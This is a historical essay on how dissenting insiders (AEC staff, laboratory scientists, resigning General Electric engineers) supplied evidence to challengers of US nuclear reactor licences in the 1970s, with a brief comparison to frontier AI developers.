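# Resigning engineers and dissident insiders as sources of evidence against nuclear plants and frontier AI developers

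## Why challengers to reactor licences lacked evidence

Insider evidence is what current or former employees of a company or its regulator can tell outsiders about the safety of what the company builds. It mattered a good deal in American disputes over nuclear power in the 1970s. Citizens' groups that opposed licences for new reactors at public hearings found that the electricity companies, the manufacturers and the government held nearly all the technical facts. Much of what the groups learned came from insiders: scientists in government laboratories, engineers who resigned from General Electric, the regulator's staff, and employees who wrote confidential company reports. More recently, staff leaving the companies that train the most capable AI models have also issued warnings.

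The nuclear disputes grew out of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which ended the federal government's monopoly on reactors by letting private companies own them. The Act required the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The regulator's own historians, Walker and Wellock (2010), write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in one agency. In January 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation but kept the AEC's way of licensing reactors.

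### How a reactor got its licence

An electricity company that wanted to build a reactor needed two approvals. For the first, a construction permit, it filed a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental report. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to fifteen experts from outside government, studied these for about a year. A three-member licensing board then held a compulsory public hearing. One member was a lawyer, and the AEC usually chose the other two for their technical knowledge. The AEC had to find "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, but it did not need to see a finished design.

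The second approval, the operating licence, came when the plant was nearly ready to run. At this stage there was a hearing only if somebody with an affected interest asked for one, as Gross (1976) explains in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, so people had to know that they could ask. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, came across an AEC notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. The press had ignored the notice. Ford took the matter to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group filed its petition hours before the deadline, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*.

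Two-stage licensing suited a young industry that could not answer every safety question in advance, but it suited challengers much less well. In 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC in an internal report that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC granted the permit anyway, by three votes to one, expecting the company to settle the open questions before it started the plant. A labour union fought the permit up to the Supreme Court, which sided with the AEC in 1961. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". A challenger might thus have to argue at the first hearing before the relevant data existed,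 and at the second after the plant had been built.

The same case shows that much of the public process existed because of an insider. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit, had already revealed the advisory committee's doubts at a congressional budget hearing and outlined its report to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC. Anderson told the governor of Michigan about the report, and the governor asked for a copy. The AEC refused, saying the document was internal. Walker and Wellock trace the reforms of 1957 to this quarrel. Congress ordered public hearings on reactor applications that year and made the advisory committee's licensing reports public.

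In a contested case, the applicant and the AEC's regulatory staff were both parties. The applicant had the backing of the vendor, the company that had designed and sold the reactor. General Electric and Westinghouse were the leading vendors. The intervenors were people or groups the board admitted to contest the licence. Formally, they had the same rights as the other parties to offer evidence, question witnesses and demand documents.

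### Where the knowledge was

Vendors in the 1960s sold large reactors before anyone had run one. Utilities ordered 20 units in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them of 800 megawatts or more, although operating experience stopped at around 200 megawatts. The safety case for such a plant therefore relied heavily on calculation. The accident that worried experts most was a broken pipe that drains the cooling water from the reactor core. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and will melt unless an emergency system floods the core again within about a minute. Engineers used computer programs, which they called codes, to predict whether the system would do this in time. The vendors owned the codes, and an outsider could not dispute the predictions without knowing which assumptions the codes used and which experiments supported them.

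Most of those experiments took place in the AEC's laboratories. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers at its Idaho test station heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape, and injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The results contradicted the codes, but they did not prove that working systems would fail, because a real core is 144 inches long and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways too. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and, as Walker and Wellock record, withheld information about them even from its overseers in Congress while a task force looked for an answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists heard of the tests from a Chicago citizens' group and released a report on them in July 1971. National television news covered the report that evening, and the AEC's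 hearings on emergency cooling followed in 1972.

The regulatory staff had expertise and a duty to the public, but by the time a hearing opened they had usually settled their objections with the applicant in private and concluded, at least informally, that the licence should be issued. *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (Green, 1972) described the AEC and the applicant as "typically allied" at hearings. The staff were also overloaded. Between 1965 and 1970 their caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while their number grew by about half. They need not have acted in bad faith, since people who have resolved their doubts beforehand will defend the result. This left intervenors at a disadvantage because the doubts, and the reasons for dropping them, stayed in the agency's files.

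Intervenors also had little money. Gross gives $100,000 as the average cost of opposing a plant, while a utility might budget $500,000 to $1 million. Even a rich intervenor would have struggled to hire nuclear experts, because nearly all of them worked for the industry or the AEC, and the rest could lose consulting contracts or research grants. Intervenors relied instead on graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who became the Union of Concerned Scientists' chief expert on emergency cooling, later admitted that when the group wrote its first report he was unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

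Gross was arguing the intervenors' case, and she relies heavily on *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, a 1974 book by Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper. The book's evidence was substantial, and Duffey's review mentions 48 days at hearings and interviews with over 100 people. The review also says that the study's advisory committee had mostly environmental connections. Some of the harsher judgements, such as Ebbin's testimony to Congress that the result of a hearing "seemed preordained", may reflect environmental sympathies. The imbalance in knowledge is harder to doubt, since the regulator's own historians describe the withheld tests.

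### The lawful routes to information

To enter a case, an intervenor had to name the specific issues, called contentions, that it wanted the board to decide. It gained the right to demand documents only afterwards, so it had to say what was wrong with the plant before seeing the papers that might show it.

A vague worry would not do as a contention, and nor would many precise ones. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, sets out the obstacles. A plant that met the regulations enjoyed a presumption of safety, which an intervenor could overcome only with circumstances peculiar to that plant. If a problem was common to all reactors of a type, the staff could class it as "generic" and leave it to separate proceedings. An appeal board ruled in 1977, in a case about the River Bend plant, that an intervenor who raised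 a generic problem had to show a special link between it and the plant at issue. There is a sensible reason for such rules, since nobody wants to argue every regulation afresh at every site. But they pushed the challenger towards facts about one particular plant, and the applicant and the vendor held those. (The NRC later made its hearings much less formal while placing new restrictions on the parties, as Judge Selya noted in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc*.)

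Once the board had admitted a contention, the intervenor could use discovery to obtain documents and testimony from another party before the hearing. A request for everything on emergency cooling is likely to draw an objection or an unmanageable volume of documents. But if the intervenor can identify a memorandum by its author and date, the other side must produce it or give a reason for refusing, and the board can rule on that reason. By 1971 Myron Cherry, a lawyer who represented intervenors, was writing about the AEC's habit of restricting what it released. Vendors were usually suppliers to a party and not parties themselves, so getting their files could take a subpoena. Intervenors had the right to subpoena in hearings on individual plants, but the AEC refused it in the national hearings on emergency cooling.

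The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, whether or not they are party to a case. But a requester must describe the record, and the Act does not give access to a private company's files. It also exempts trade secrets and many internal memoranda, which are the papers a critic of a reactor would most want. In 1974 Senator Lee Metcalf unsuccessfully proposed opening both kinds of record at the NRC where they concerned safety. FOIA was of some use as a threat. When faced with a FOIA lawsuit in 1972, the AEC released most of the documents that intervenors had demanded for the emergency cooling hearings.

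That left challengers with cross-examining the other side's witnesses. Cross-examination works best when the questioner already knows the answer or has a document that contradicts the witness. Without either, the questioner mostly lets a well-prepared engineer repeat the written testimony.

### What an insider could supply

All these routes assume that the challenger knows what to look for. An insider could help in four ways.

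1. An insider can reveal that a problem exists. The governor of Michigan could ask for the advisory committee's report in 1956 only because a commissioner had talked about it.
2. An insider can say where the document is. The AEC's civilian reactor reports were not secret, but few copies circulated. The Union of Concerned Scientists got its first large batch in June 1971 because an MIT physicist who was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, picked them up at Ford's request.
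3. An insider can explain how to read it. Kendall worked out from Oak Ridge's test data that damaged fuel rods could block the flow of coolant. He then asked the laboratory's scientists whether he was using their data properly, and they thought he was, within the limits of its accuracy.
4. An insider can be a witness able to swear to it. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC's laboratory at Livermore in California, testified at licensing hearings from 1969 about the cancer risk from routine releases of radioactivity. In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits.

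The Livermore case is suggestive when compared with the other major question, the risk of a catastrophic accident. Until 1971, citizens' groups had found no respectable technical basis for their fears of an accident, so in hearings they argued about routine radiation and the warming of rivers instead. Expert testimony was not the only pressure on the AEC over its radiation limits, so one should not credit the change to two men alone.

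Few insiders could supply all four kinds of help. A memorandum sent anonymously may come with nobody to explain it or vouch for it at the hearing, while an engineer who resigns can explain and testify but may have to leave the documents behind.

Congress nearly gave intervenors a lawful substitute. While it was writing the law that created the NRC, the Senate backed an amendment by Edward Kennedy to pay the reasonable costs of intervenors who needed the money and were likely to contribute usefully. It also backed one by Metcalf to give them special studies and technical assistance. Gross reads this second amendment as also letting the NRC's own reactor experts advise intervenors and testify for them without fear of reprisal. The House insisted on removing both. Representative Chet Holifield warned that technical assistance would add cost and "inordinate delays" to a process that already took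 eight to ten years.

The evidence on delay was weaker than Holifield suggested. A Federal Power Commission survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973 attributed nine plant-months of delay to legal challenges and 84 to poor labour productivity. But those challenges came from intervenors with hardly any money, and better-funded challenges might have taken longer. Without either amendment, an intervenor who wanted to hear from a reactor engineer inside the industry or the NRC generally had to wait until one chose to speak out.

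Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like reactor vendors, they hold most of the technical knowledge about their products, and they run many of the safety tests themselves. But they can release a model without a public licensing hearing comparable to the AEC's, where a critic could become a party, file a contention, obtain documents through discovery and question the company's engineers under oath. An insider can still reveal a problem, point to a document or explain what it means, but needs another forum, such as a lawsuit or a legislative inquiry, to give sworn evidence.

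## Leaked memos and dissenting scientists in the emergency cooling hearings

The AEC's national hearings on emergency cooling opened in January 1972, and the intervenors there had all four kinds of help from insiders. Under questioning, government scientists and regulatory staff gave evidence against the AEC's own rules.

### What the cooling system had to do

An emergency core cooling system sprays or floods the core with water after a pipe break. It has to protect the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel. The cladding normally stays at about 600°F. Without water it heats up, swells and may burst. At still higher temperatures it reacts with steam, which produces more heat, gives off hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter, and water cannot circulate properly through a collapsed core. An emergency system that delivered all its water too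 late could therefore still fail.

The AEC once counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if the core melted. It had lost that confidence by 1966, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), because a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident. The AEC planned to test it in a small reactor in Idaho, but the project kept falling behind schedule, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main tests to start until late 1974. Meanwhile, Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, was giving breeder reactors a growing share of a tight safety budget. Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

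This is why the crude Idaho tests of late 1970, in which most of the emergency water ran out through the break, mattered so much. The test model had one coolant loop, while a power reactor has two to four, so the water in a real plant would have had other ways to reach the core. But the AEC was relying on its codes in place of full-scale experiments, and one scientist who worked on the tests said "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". The AEC also couldn't repeat the tests quickly, because the laboratory had dismantled the model to build a better one and eight of the twelve researchers were due to lose their jobs for lack of money.

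In a second set of results, Oak Ridge researchers found that overheated cladding might swell by more than 100 per cent and block the flow of water. Industry experiments had indicated that it would swell by no more than 60 per cent. The researchers also found that the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F, while the vendors maintained that it would withstand temperatures up to 2,700°F.

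### The Interim Criteria of June 1971

The AEC announced its Interim Criteria on 19 June 1971. Applicants now had to calculate what would happen after a major pipe break and show that the cladding would stay at or below 2,300°F, that it would cool before it became brittle, and that no more than 1 per cent of it would react with steam or water. The AEC took some account of the Idaho result by requiring applicants to assume that any emergency water injected during the "blowdown", the first violent rush of coolant out of the break, would be lost. This would amount to a quarter to a third of the supply.

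*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* says that every reactor then running or up for a licence could satisfy the criteria, and calls them "remarkably convenient" for the industry. That is a little harsh, since Walker records that a few plants faced power cuts, estimated at 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida, and that the vendors did not like this. But Walker concludes that the AEC rushed the criteria out mainly for political reasons. It wanted to reassure licensing boards and to have a position on the subject before congressional hearings opened on 22 June. Its task force, under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer, had not finished its technical report, and some members thought the codes were unproven on key points.

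### From the reports to the people who wrote them

The Union of Concerned Scientists could not match the AEC's knowledge of reactors, so Kendall, Ford and James MacKenzie, the physicist who chaired the group, looked for the weakest assumption in the AEC's case, reasoning that the whole case depended on it. They chose the assumption that the core would keep its shape during an accident and compared it with Oak Ridge's published tests on fuel rods. In October 1971 they published a critique of the Interim Criteria, and a month later they visited the people who had done the tests.

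The three visitors had read the laboratory's reports before they arrived, which seems to have made the visit productive. Donald Trauger, Oak Ridge's associate director, wrote to Shaw afterwards that they were "intimately familiar" with the published literature. Kendall estimated from the laboratory's data that about 85 per cent of the fuel rods could help to close off 70 to 100 per cent of a coolant channel. To the visitors' surprise, the scientists largely shared their misgivings about the new rules. The three left with more documents and, more usefully, an idea of whom to question and about what. Ford and Kendall made similar trips to the Idaho test station and to the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, an AEC contractor, where officials were less welcoming but the scientists were willing to discuss their own work.

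The Oak Ridge visit was not secret. Trauger told AEC headquarters about it that month, and Myron Cherry, the intervenors' lawyer, later put Trauger's letter into the hearing record.

### How the documents came out

On 26 November 1971 the AEC ordered a single national hearing on the criteria, so that it would not have to defend them again at every plant. Ford had questioned witnesses that month before the licensing board for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, and in December the board told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the criteria.

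*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the main parties as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Lawyers for the vendors and utilities objected to Ford acting as a "technical interrogator" because he was an economist who had never studied physics at college. The board provisionally allowed it, and he and Cherry did most of the questioning.

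Cherry began by demanding the internal papers of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The hearing board resisted, but the commissioners overruled it in February 1972, under the threat of a FOIA lawsuit. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) describes the release as discretionary, covering memoranda that the AEC could lawfully have withheld. The AEC may have had that discretion and still been responding to the threat, because an agency that thinks it could keep its papers may release them to avoid a public fight. The parties received more than 50,000 pages, and the staff memoranda among them revealed considerable uncertainty inside the AEC.

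Cherry also received papers by mail in unmarked envelopes. "The AEC leaks like a sieve," he said. It is hard to separate the effect of these papers from that of the officially released ones.

A member of the AEC's legal staff accidentally gave Ford a sheet headed "Hints At Being a Witness", whose tenth hint was "Never disagree with established policy". The sheet makes agreement among AEC witnesses less convincing, though it has no bearing on whether emergency cooling works. However, the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, had telephoned Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, to ask that the laboratory's people testify "fully and without reservation".

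### Rosen and Colmar

Morris Rosen headed the AEC branch that dealt with the performance of reactor systems, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. On 1 June 1971, while the task force was still drafting the Interim Criteria, they sent it their final objections. The task force planned to prescribe how each vendor should run its code and then license plants based on the results. Rosen and Colmar rejected the whole plan, writing that system performance could not be "defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing".

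The memorandum was useful to Cherry largely because of its date, which proved that the objection had reached the task force before the AEC adopted the criteria. The memorandum also showed that the objection came from the people whose job was to judge the codes.

Both men then testified, and went further than they had in writing. Rosen submitted an eighty-page critique and said that margins of safety "once thought to exist do not". Colmar told the hearing about weaknesses in emergency cooling that had come to light in February 1970, months before the Idaho tests, while Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs was being corrected. He called the Interim Criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactor power reduced somewhat until there were better experiments.

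### Lauben's 20 per cent

The most instructive evidence came from G. Norman Lauben, who worked in Rosen's department and had served on the task force. When Cherry asked whether any task force members present could not personally support the official testimony, Lauben reluctantly raised his hand.

To show that a plant passed the test, the applicant ran a computer code that calculated the highest temperature the cladding would reach. The result depended on many inputs, some of which engineers had taken from small experiments. The limit was 2,300°F, so a plant with a hypothetical result of 2,250°F would have passed by fifty degrees.

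Lauben said that if one input were as little as 20 per cent lower, cooling systems that passed under the Interim Criteria might be unable to prevent a meltdown. In the invented case, the lower value might raise the calculated temperature from 2,250°F to 2,600°F. Other witnesses testified that a difference of 20 per cent was within the uncertainty of measurement. The experiments were therefore consistent with both temperatures and could not be used to distinguish a plant that passed from one that failed. The fifty-degree margin would be much smaller than the error in the calculated temperature.

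In the AEC's defense, it had deliberately made other parts of the calculation pessimistic. It assumed that the largest pipe would break completely, that the water injected during blowdown would be lost, and that all the fuel rods would become equally hot. Those assumptions could overstate the danger by enough to make up for one optimistic input, and Hanauer insisted that the criteria as a whole were conservative enough. So Lauben had not proved that any reactor would melt. But the AEC now had to show that its pessimistic assumptions outweighed the optimistic one, and Lauben thought there was too little experimental evidence to justify taking the chance.

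Cherry then asked Hanauer which of the two men understood this area better. "I think Mr. Lauben does," Hanauer replied.

Hanauer was conceding a point about expertise and had not changed position on the criteria. It was a damaging concession all the same. Where experiments were missing, the AEC was asking the public to rely on the engineering judgement of its staff, and the head of the task force had just said that the better judge of this question was the one who disagreed. An outsider could hardly have found the weak spot unaided, since that required knowing which of a code's many inputs the result was most sensitive to. (Hanauer (1972) would question another safety feature that September, in an internal memorandum on containments designed to condense steam.)

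### The laboratory scientists

In June 1971 the AEC stopped funding experiments on fuel rod failure by P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, protested at the time that "no one really knows" what would happen in a core that lost its coolant. Rittenhouse's written testimony for the hearings was bland, but under Cherry's questioning Rittenhouse sharply criticized the Interim Criteria and claimed that a great many colleagues felt the same. Asked to back this up, Rittenhouse read a list of twenty-eight names into the record.

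The list was weak evidence about cooling because it reported the opinions of people whom nobody had yet questioned. It was much better evidence about the state of expert opinion. The AEC had been presenting its criteria as the considered view of experts, but the list named people in AEC laboratories and headquarters whom anyone could question.

Cottrell, who was on the list, had already written to the AEC's director of regulation in December 1971. In that letter, Cottrell and colleagues said they were "not certain" the criteria would give reasonable assurance that emergency cooling would work. Reasonable assurance was the standard the AEC had to meet before it could license a plant. One of Cottrell's superiors telephoned headquarters to ask for the letter back, calling it only a draft. Cottrell testified that it was not a draft and that it represented the views of a number of the laboratory's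 safety experts. The letter contained no call to shut reactors down, and Walker notes that Cottrell accepted that gaps in knowledge ruled out definitive criteria for the time being and offered to help improve the interim ones.

J. Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety research at Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho tests. On 4 April 1972 Haire admitted under cross-examination that Aerojet sent its reports to Shaw's office before publication and had been required to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. Cherry put this to Shaw the next day. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" if it meant keeping reports factual and free of speculation. There was a case for this, since the Idaho model bore little resemblance to a power reactor. But Haire was recalled the following day and testified that the editing was not really about technical disagreements.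 He said Shaw's division wanted to avoid spending time on questions from the public, and that Shaw's deputy for reactor safety had told him so "in substance".

Haire's testimony is relevant to more than one set of tests. The intervenors had started from published reports, and an outsider who relied only on the Idaho reports would have found the measurements but almost no discussion of what they implied.

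Shaw defended the Interim Criteria poorly. They used a formula for the heat that passes from fuel to coolant during blowdown, and Ford asked whether the formula was based on steady or changing conditions. This was a basic question, because conditions change violently during a blowdown. Shaw could not recall considering it in those terms, and could not name any document consulted in preparing the written testimony. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" Shaw, the head of the civilian reactor programme.

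### How the AEC and the industry answered

The industry at first called the dissent inside the AEC "healthy". Later it attacked the intervenors' qualifications, and in August 1972 its lawyers cross-examined Kendall and Ford. Kendall was questioned for nearly two weeks without serious damage. Westinghouse's lawyer finally asked whether anybody knew any part of the subject better than the two of them. Kendall readily agreed that the specialists knew far more. The problem, he said, was "that they are not heard", and the intervenors could say things that would otherwise have to be drawn "from reluctant mouths". This is a fair description of the group's method, and it also shows the method's limits, since the group relied on specialists who had doubts to draw out.

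The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission had a better answer than the vendors did. In its closing statement of April 1973, the staff argued that it had put the full range of opinion on the record. It had called five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet, and had also made Rosen and Colmar available. The intervenors had been able to question other parties' witnesses on more than 50 of the 122 hearing days. The staff said that most knowledgeable experts thought its proposals conservative, and that many thought them excessively so. But these were revised proposals, stricter than the Interim Criteria that the insiders had attacked, so some of the apparent agreement came from the staff's move towards its critics.

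The staff also relied on the AEC's expert advisory committee. Hanauer had admitted that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had expressed concerns about the criteria. The commissioners would not make the members testify, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered written questions from the intervenors in October. The staff quoted the committee's view that some parts of the analysis had not yet been "proven to be conservative" but that reactors could run without undue risk if the AEC applied the criteria properly.

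The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the hearing. The board excluded evidence on the likelihood of a loss of coolant and the consequences of a meltdown, and the intervenors called some of its rulings prejudicial. The staff replied that the hearing was meant to determine only whether the cooling system would control the accident, assuming one occurred. The exclusion probably kept the intervenors from presenting their most alarming material, but it also kept the industry from basing its case on the improbability of an accident.

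### What happened to the witnesses

Early in January 1972, a few weeks before the hearings opened, the AEC took Rosen out of the branch and made him an adviser. Colmar asked for a transfer. Rosen supposed he had to regard his own move as a promotion, but said, "Of course, I am off ECCS." He later left the AEC. Rosen's reassignment cannot have been a punishment for testifying, because it came before the hearings. The record does not settle whether it was a punishment for the memorandum of the previous June.

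Haire lost the safety post after testifying and went to a job in "program development". Officials denied that this was a reprisal. But the president of Aerojet had warned that if an employee's comments soured relations with the AEC, the company could not guarantee that person "will still be in his same position". At Oak Ridge, Weinberg could protect people who had fallen out of favour with Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control. Nobody needed to be dismissed for colleagues to take the point. The AEC paid for the safety research at both laboratories, so a specialist there who lost its goodwill risked losing the work. (Procedures for formal dissent came later, at the NRC.)

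### What changed in 1973

The commissioners announced the final criteria on 28 December 1973, essentially adopting what the regulatory staff had proposed in April.

| | Interim Criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation through the cladding wall | No separate limit | 17 per cent of the wall's thickness |
| Swelling and bursting of cladding | No explicit requirement | The calculation must include them |
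| Coolant flow past the hottest fuel | Average flow multiplied by 0.8 | A more realistic calculation for the hot region |

The oxidation limit probably mattered more than the hundred-degree change in the temperature limit. By Oak Ridge's figures, thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F could make cladding significantly brittle, and a rule that set only a maximum temperature would allow that. A limit on oxidation accounts for time as well as heat. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* explains that both limits are proxies for what engineers really care about, keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The limits seem to have been sound. Chung and Garde (1979) subjected oxidised cladding to thermal shock, then struck it, and found the 17 per cent and 2,200°F limits conservative.

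The insiders' strongest claim to credit is for the cladding limits. The staff said it had based both limits on embrittlement experiments in the hearing record, and Oak Ridge was a leading source of such work. Its researchers had reported early findings before the AEC chose 2,300°F, so the data alone had not been enough to produce a stricter rule. The researchers' public criticism may well have made the difference. They deserve only partial credit, however, because the AEC had already anticipated a change to combined limits on temperature and oxidation in the Interim Criteria.

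The change in the last row may not be due to Lauben. Multiplying by 0.8 is a cut of 20 per cent, which matches Lauben's figure, but *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* does not name the variable Lauben had in mind, so the match may be a coincidence.

Rosen and Colmar had objected to licensing reactors on the strength of codes that nobody had properly tested, but the AEC went on doing so with better-specified codes. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic". The evidence did not stop any plants either. In the autumn of 1972, during the hearings, the AEC told its licensing boards to leave emergency cooling aside and proceed with seventeen new reactors. The staff thought the new rules might force some plants to cut power by up to 20 per cent until they improved their systems, though others doubted this. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader took up the issue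 after studying the hearing record, and went to court when the AEC refused to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975 (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

The hearings probably had more effect on who controlled safety research. In May 1972, after consulting people at Oak Ridge, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, the laboratory's home state, proposed taking that research away from Shaw's division. The proposal failed, and Schlesinger defended Shaw. A year later a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, pushed through much the same reform and obtained Shaw's resignation within weeks. Haire and the Oak Ridge scientists had given the reasons for the reform in public and under oath, but the AEC did not adopt it until Schlesinger had left.

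## The General Electric engineers who resigned and became expert witnesses

The scientists who criticised the AEC at the emergency cooling hearings mostly did so because a lawyer was questioning them, and they expected to go back to work afterwards. By contrast, on 2 February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division at San Jose, California, resigned together, called in the press and announced that they would campaign full time against new reactors.

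Dale Bridenbaugh, 44, knew the company's plants largely through work with its customers. His résumé in the *Affidavit of Dale G. Bridenbaugh and Richard B. Hubbard* (1981) lists four years building, starting up and refuelling the first large commercial reactor. He later ran the office that handled complaints and warranty claims, and from 1973 managed 24 people who monitored how well General Electric's reactors performed. Richard Hubbard, 38, had designed control rooms and worked with government regulators. Gregory Minor, also 38, was responsible for safety and control systems. *Special Report*, an article on the California campaign, reports that Minor was Manager of Advanced Control and Instrumentation, had worked at the company for sixteen years and earned $30,000 a year.

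### A planned resignation

California was due to vote on 8 June on Proposition 15, the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, which would have restricted new reactors in the state. The three men had decided in December to leave but waited, knowing that their departure could help the campaign. They planned the announcement with James Burch, the president of Project Survival, which was campaigning for the proposition. Burch and the engineers all belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California organisation. Time's *The San Jose Three* said the foundation sought to strengthen human relationships and instil a reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. He spent the next six months as a volunteer on ballot campaigns in California and four other western states. Voters defeated Proposition 15.

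General Electric replied that none of the men had told their managers of any general worry about the job or nuclear energy. The engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts. Both could be true, since an engineer can press for a repair to one part of a plant without expressing doubt about the industry. Bridenbaugh's obituary, the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam* (2025), describes unsuccessful attempts to get General Electric, the utilities and the NRC to deal with a weakness in the containment. It was written by a campaigning ally half a century later, so it doesn't settle the matter.

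Time granted that the three had good technical reputations but complained that their press conference offered no new arguments to explain their sudden change of mind. Minor spoke of the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and said, "I thought we had built in overkill." The men also objected to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and were disturbed by India's nuclear explosion. A specialist in reactor controls is well placed to judge how a fire affects safety systems but has no particular expertise in the spread of nuclear weapons.

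### What they told Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard the three on 18 February, along with Robert Pollard, who had just resigned from the NRC. The committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, had been the leading supporter of nuclear power in the Senate for two decades. Nader wrote the week before the hearing, in his column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, that Pastore had invited the witnesses and was already demanding that the NRC answer its critics.

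Some of their statements criticized the whole industry. *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976), a Reuter report in the Michigan Daily, quotes Minor calling nuclear fission "so dangerous that it now threatens the very existence of life". Minor also said that the industry had come close to serious accidents and that its plutonium would burden people for hundreds of thousands of years. Bridenbaugh thought that only "a militaristic type" of supervision could make the plants safe, and that many of them fell short of federal standards and should close. Hubbard made the more practical proposal that older plants be inspected and no new ones started until engineers had solved all the safety problems.

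Senator Pastore was polite but unconvinced. He reminded the witnesses that they were scientists who "knew when you started that radiation kills people", and asked whether a nuclear accident had ever killed anyone. Bridenbaugh answered that they had come to discuss technical flaws and their possible consequences. This was reasonable, since a record of a few dozen reactors over a few years provided little evidence about rare accidents. But that record also could not establish that the danger was as great as Minor said.

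Bridenbaugh blamed the rush to get plants running and did not accuse General Electric of negligence or wrongdoing. Someone who only wanted to damage a former employer would probably have gone further.

### The company's answers on specific defects

The engineers' claims about particular parts of the reactor were much easier to test. The day before the hearing, NRC chairman William Anders had asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review whatever the men had said or would say about safety. The committee divided the review among five working groups. On 25 March, General Electric's managers went through several of the claims in public, and the transcript is the committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976).

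| The engineers' claim | General Electric's answer |
|---|---|
| Feedwater spargers, the pipes that distribute returning water inside the reactor, crack, and operators cannot detect the cracks while the plant is running | Six of twenty inspected plants had cracks, but every sparger was still in place. A large break would show up as uneven power across the core |
| Vibration damages the core, and the repair involves drilling radioactive fuel at high risk to the public | Plants with worn fuel channels cut power and plugged the holes that caused the vibration. Utilities could avoid drilling old fuel by loading new fuel with the holes already in it |
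| Vibration also breaks the seals on instruments in the core | Radiation makes the seals brittle. They failed in older models too, which hardly vibrate |
| Control rods lose boron, which they need in order to stop the chain reaction | The rods that failed, at the Dresden 1 plant, were special test rods |
| Part of the mechanism that drives the control rods cracks | No drive had failed to work because of it, and drives had passed tests at up to six times their expected life |
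| Makeshift devices guard against a control rod dropping out of the core | These were properly designed systems. The engineers had also named the wrong one, a monitor that works only above 30 per cent power, when a dropped rod matters only at low power |

General Electric seems to have had the stronger argument about the seals and the dropped rod. If seals also fail where there is little vibration, vibration is probably not the main cause. The company accepted that the damage to the spargers, worn channels and rod drives was real, but disputed how much it mattered.

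A more awkward concession was that General Electric had found its calculations overstated how effectively the control rods would shut down a reactor towards the end of a load of fuel. After it corrected them, some plants had to run below full power at that stage. Ron Engel, one of the managers, called this an economic concern and not a safety one. That was true only because the plants had reduced their power. If they had kept running as before, the safety margin would have been smaller than the original calculations showed.

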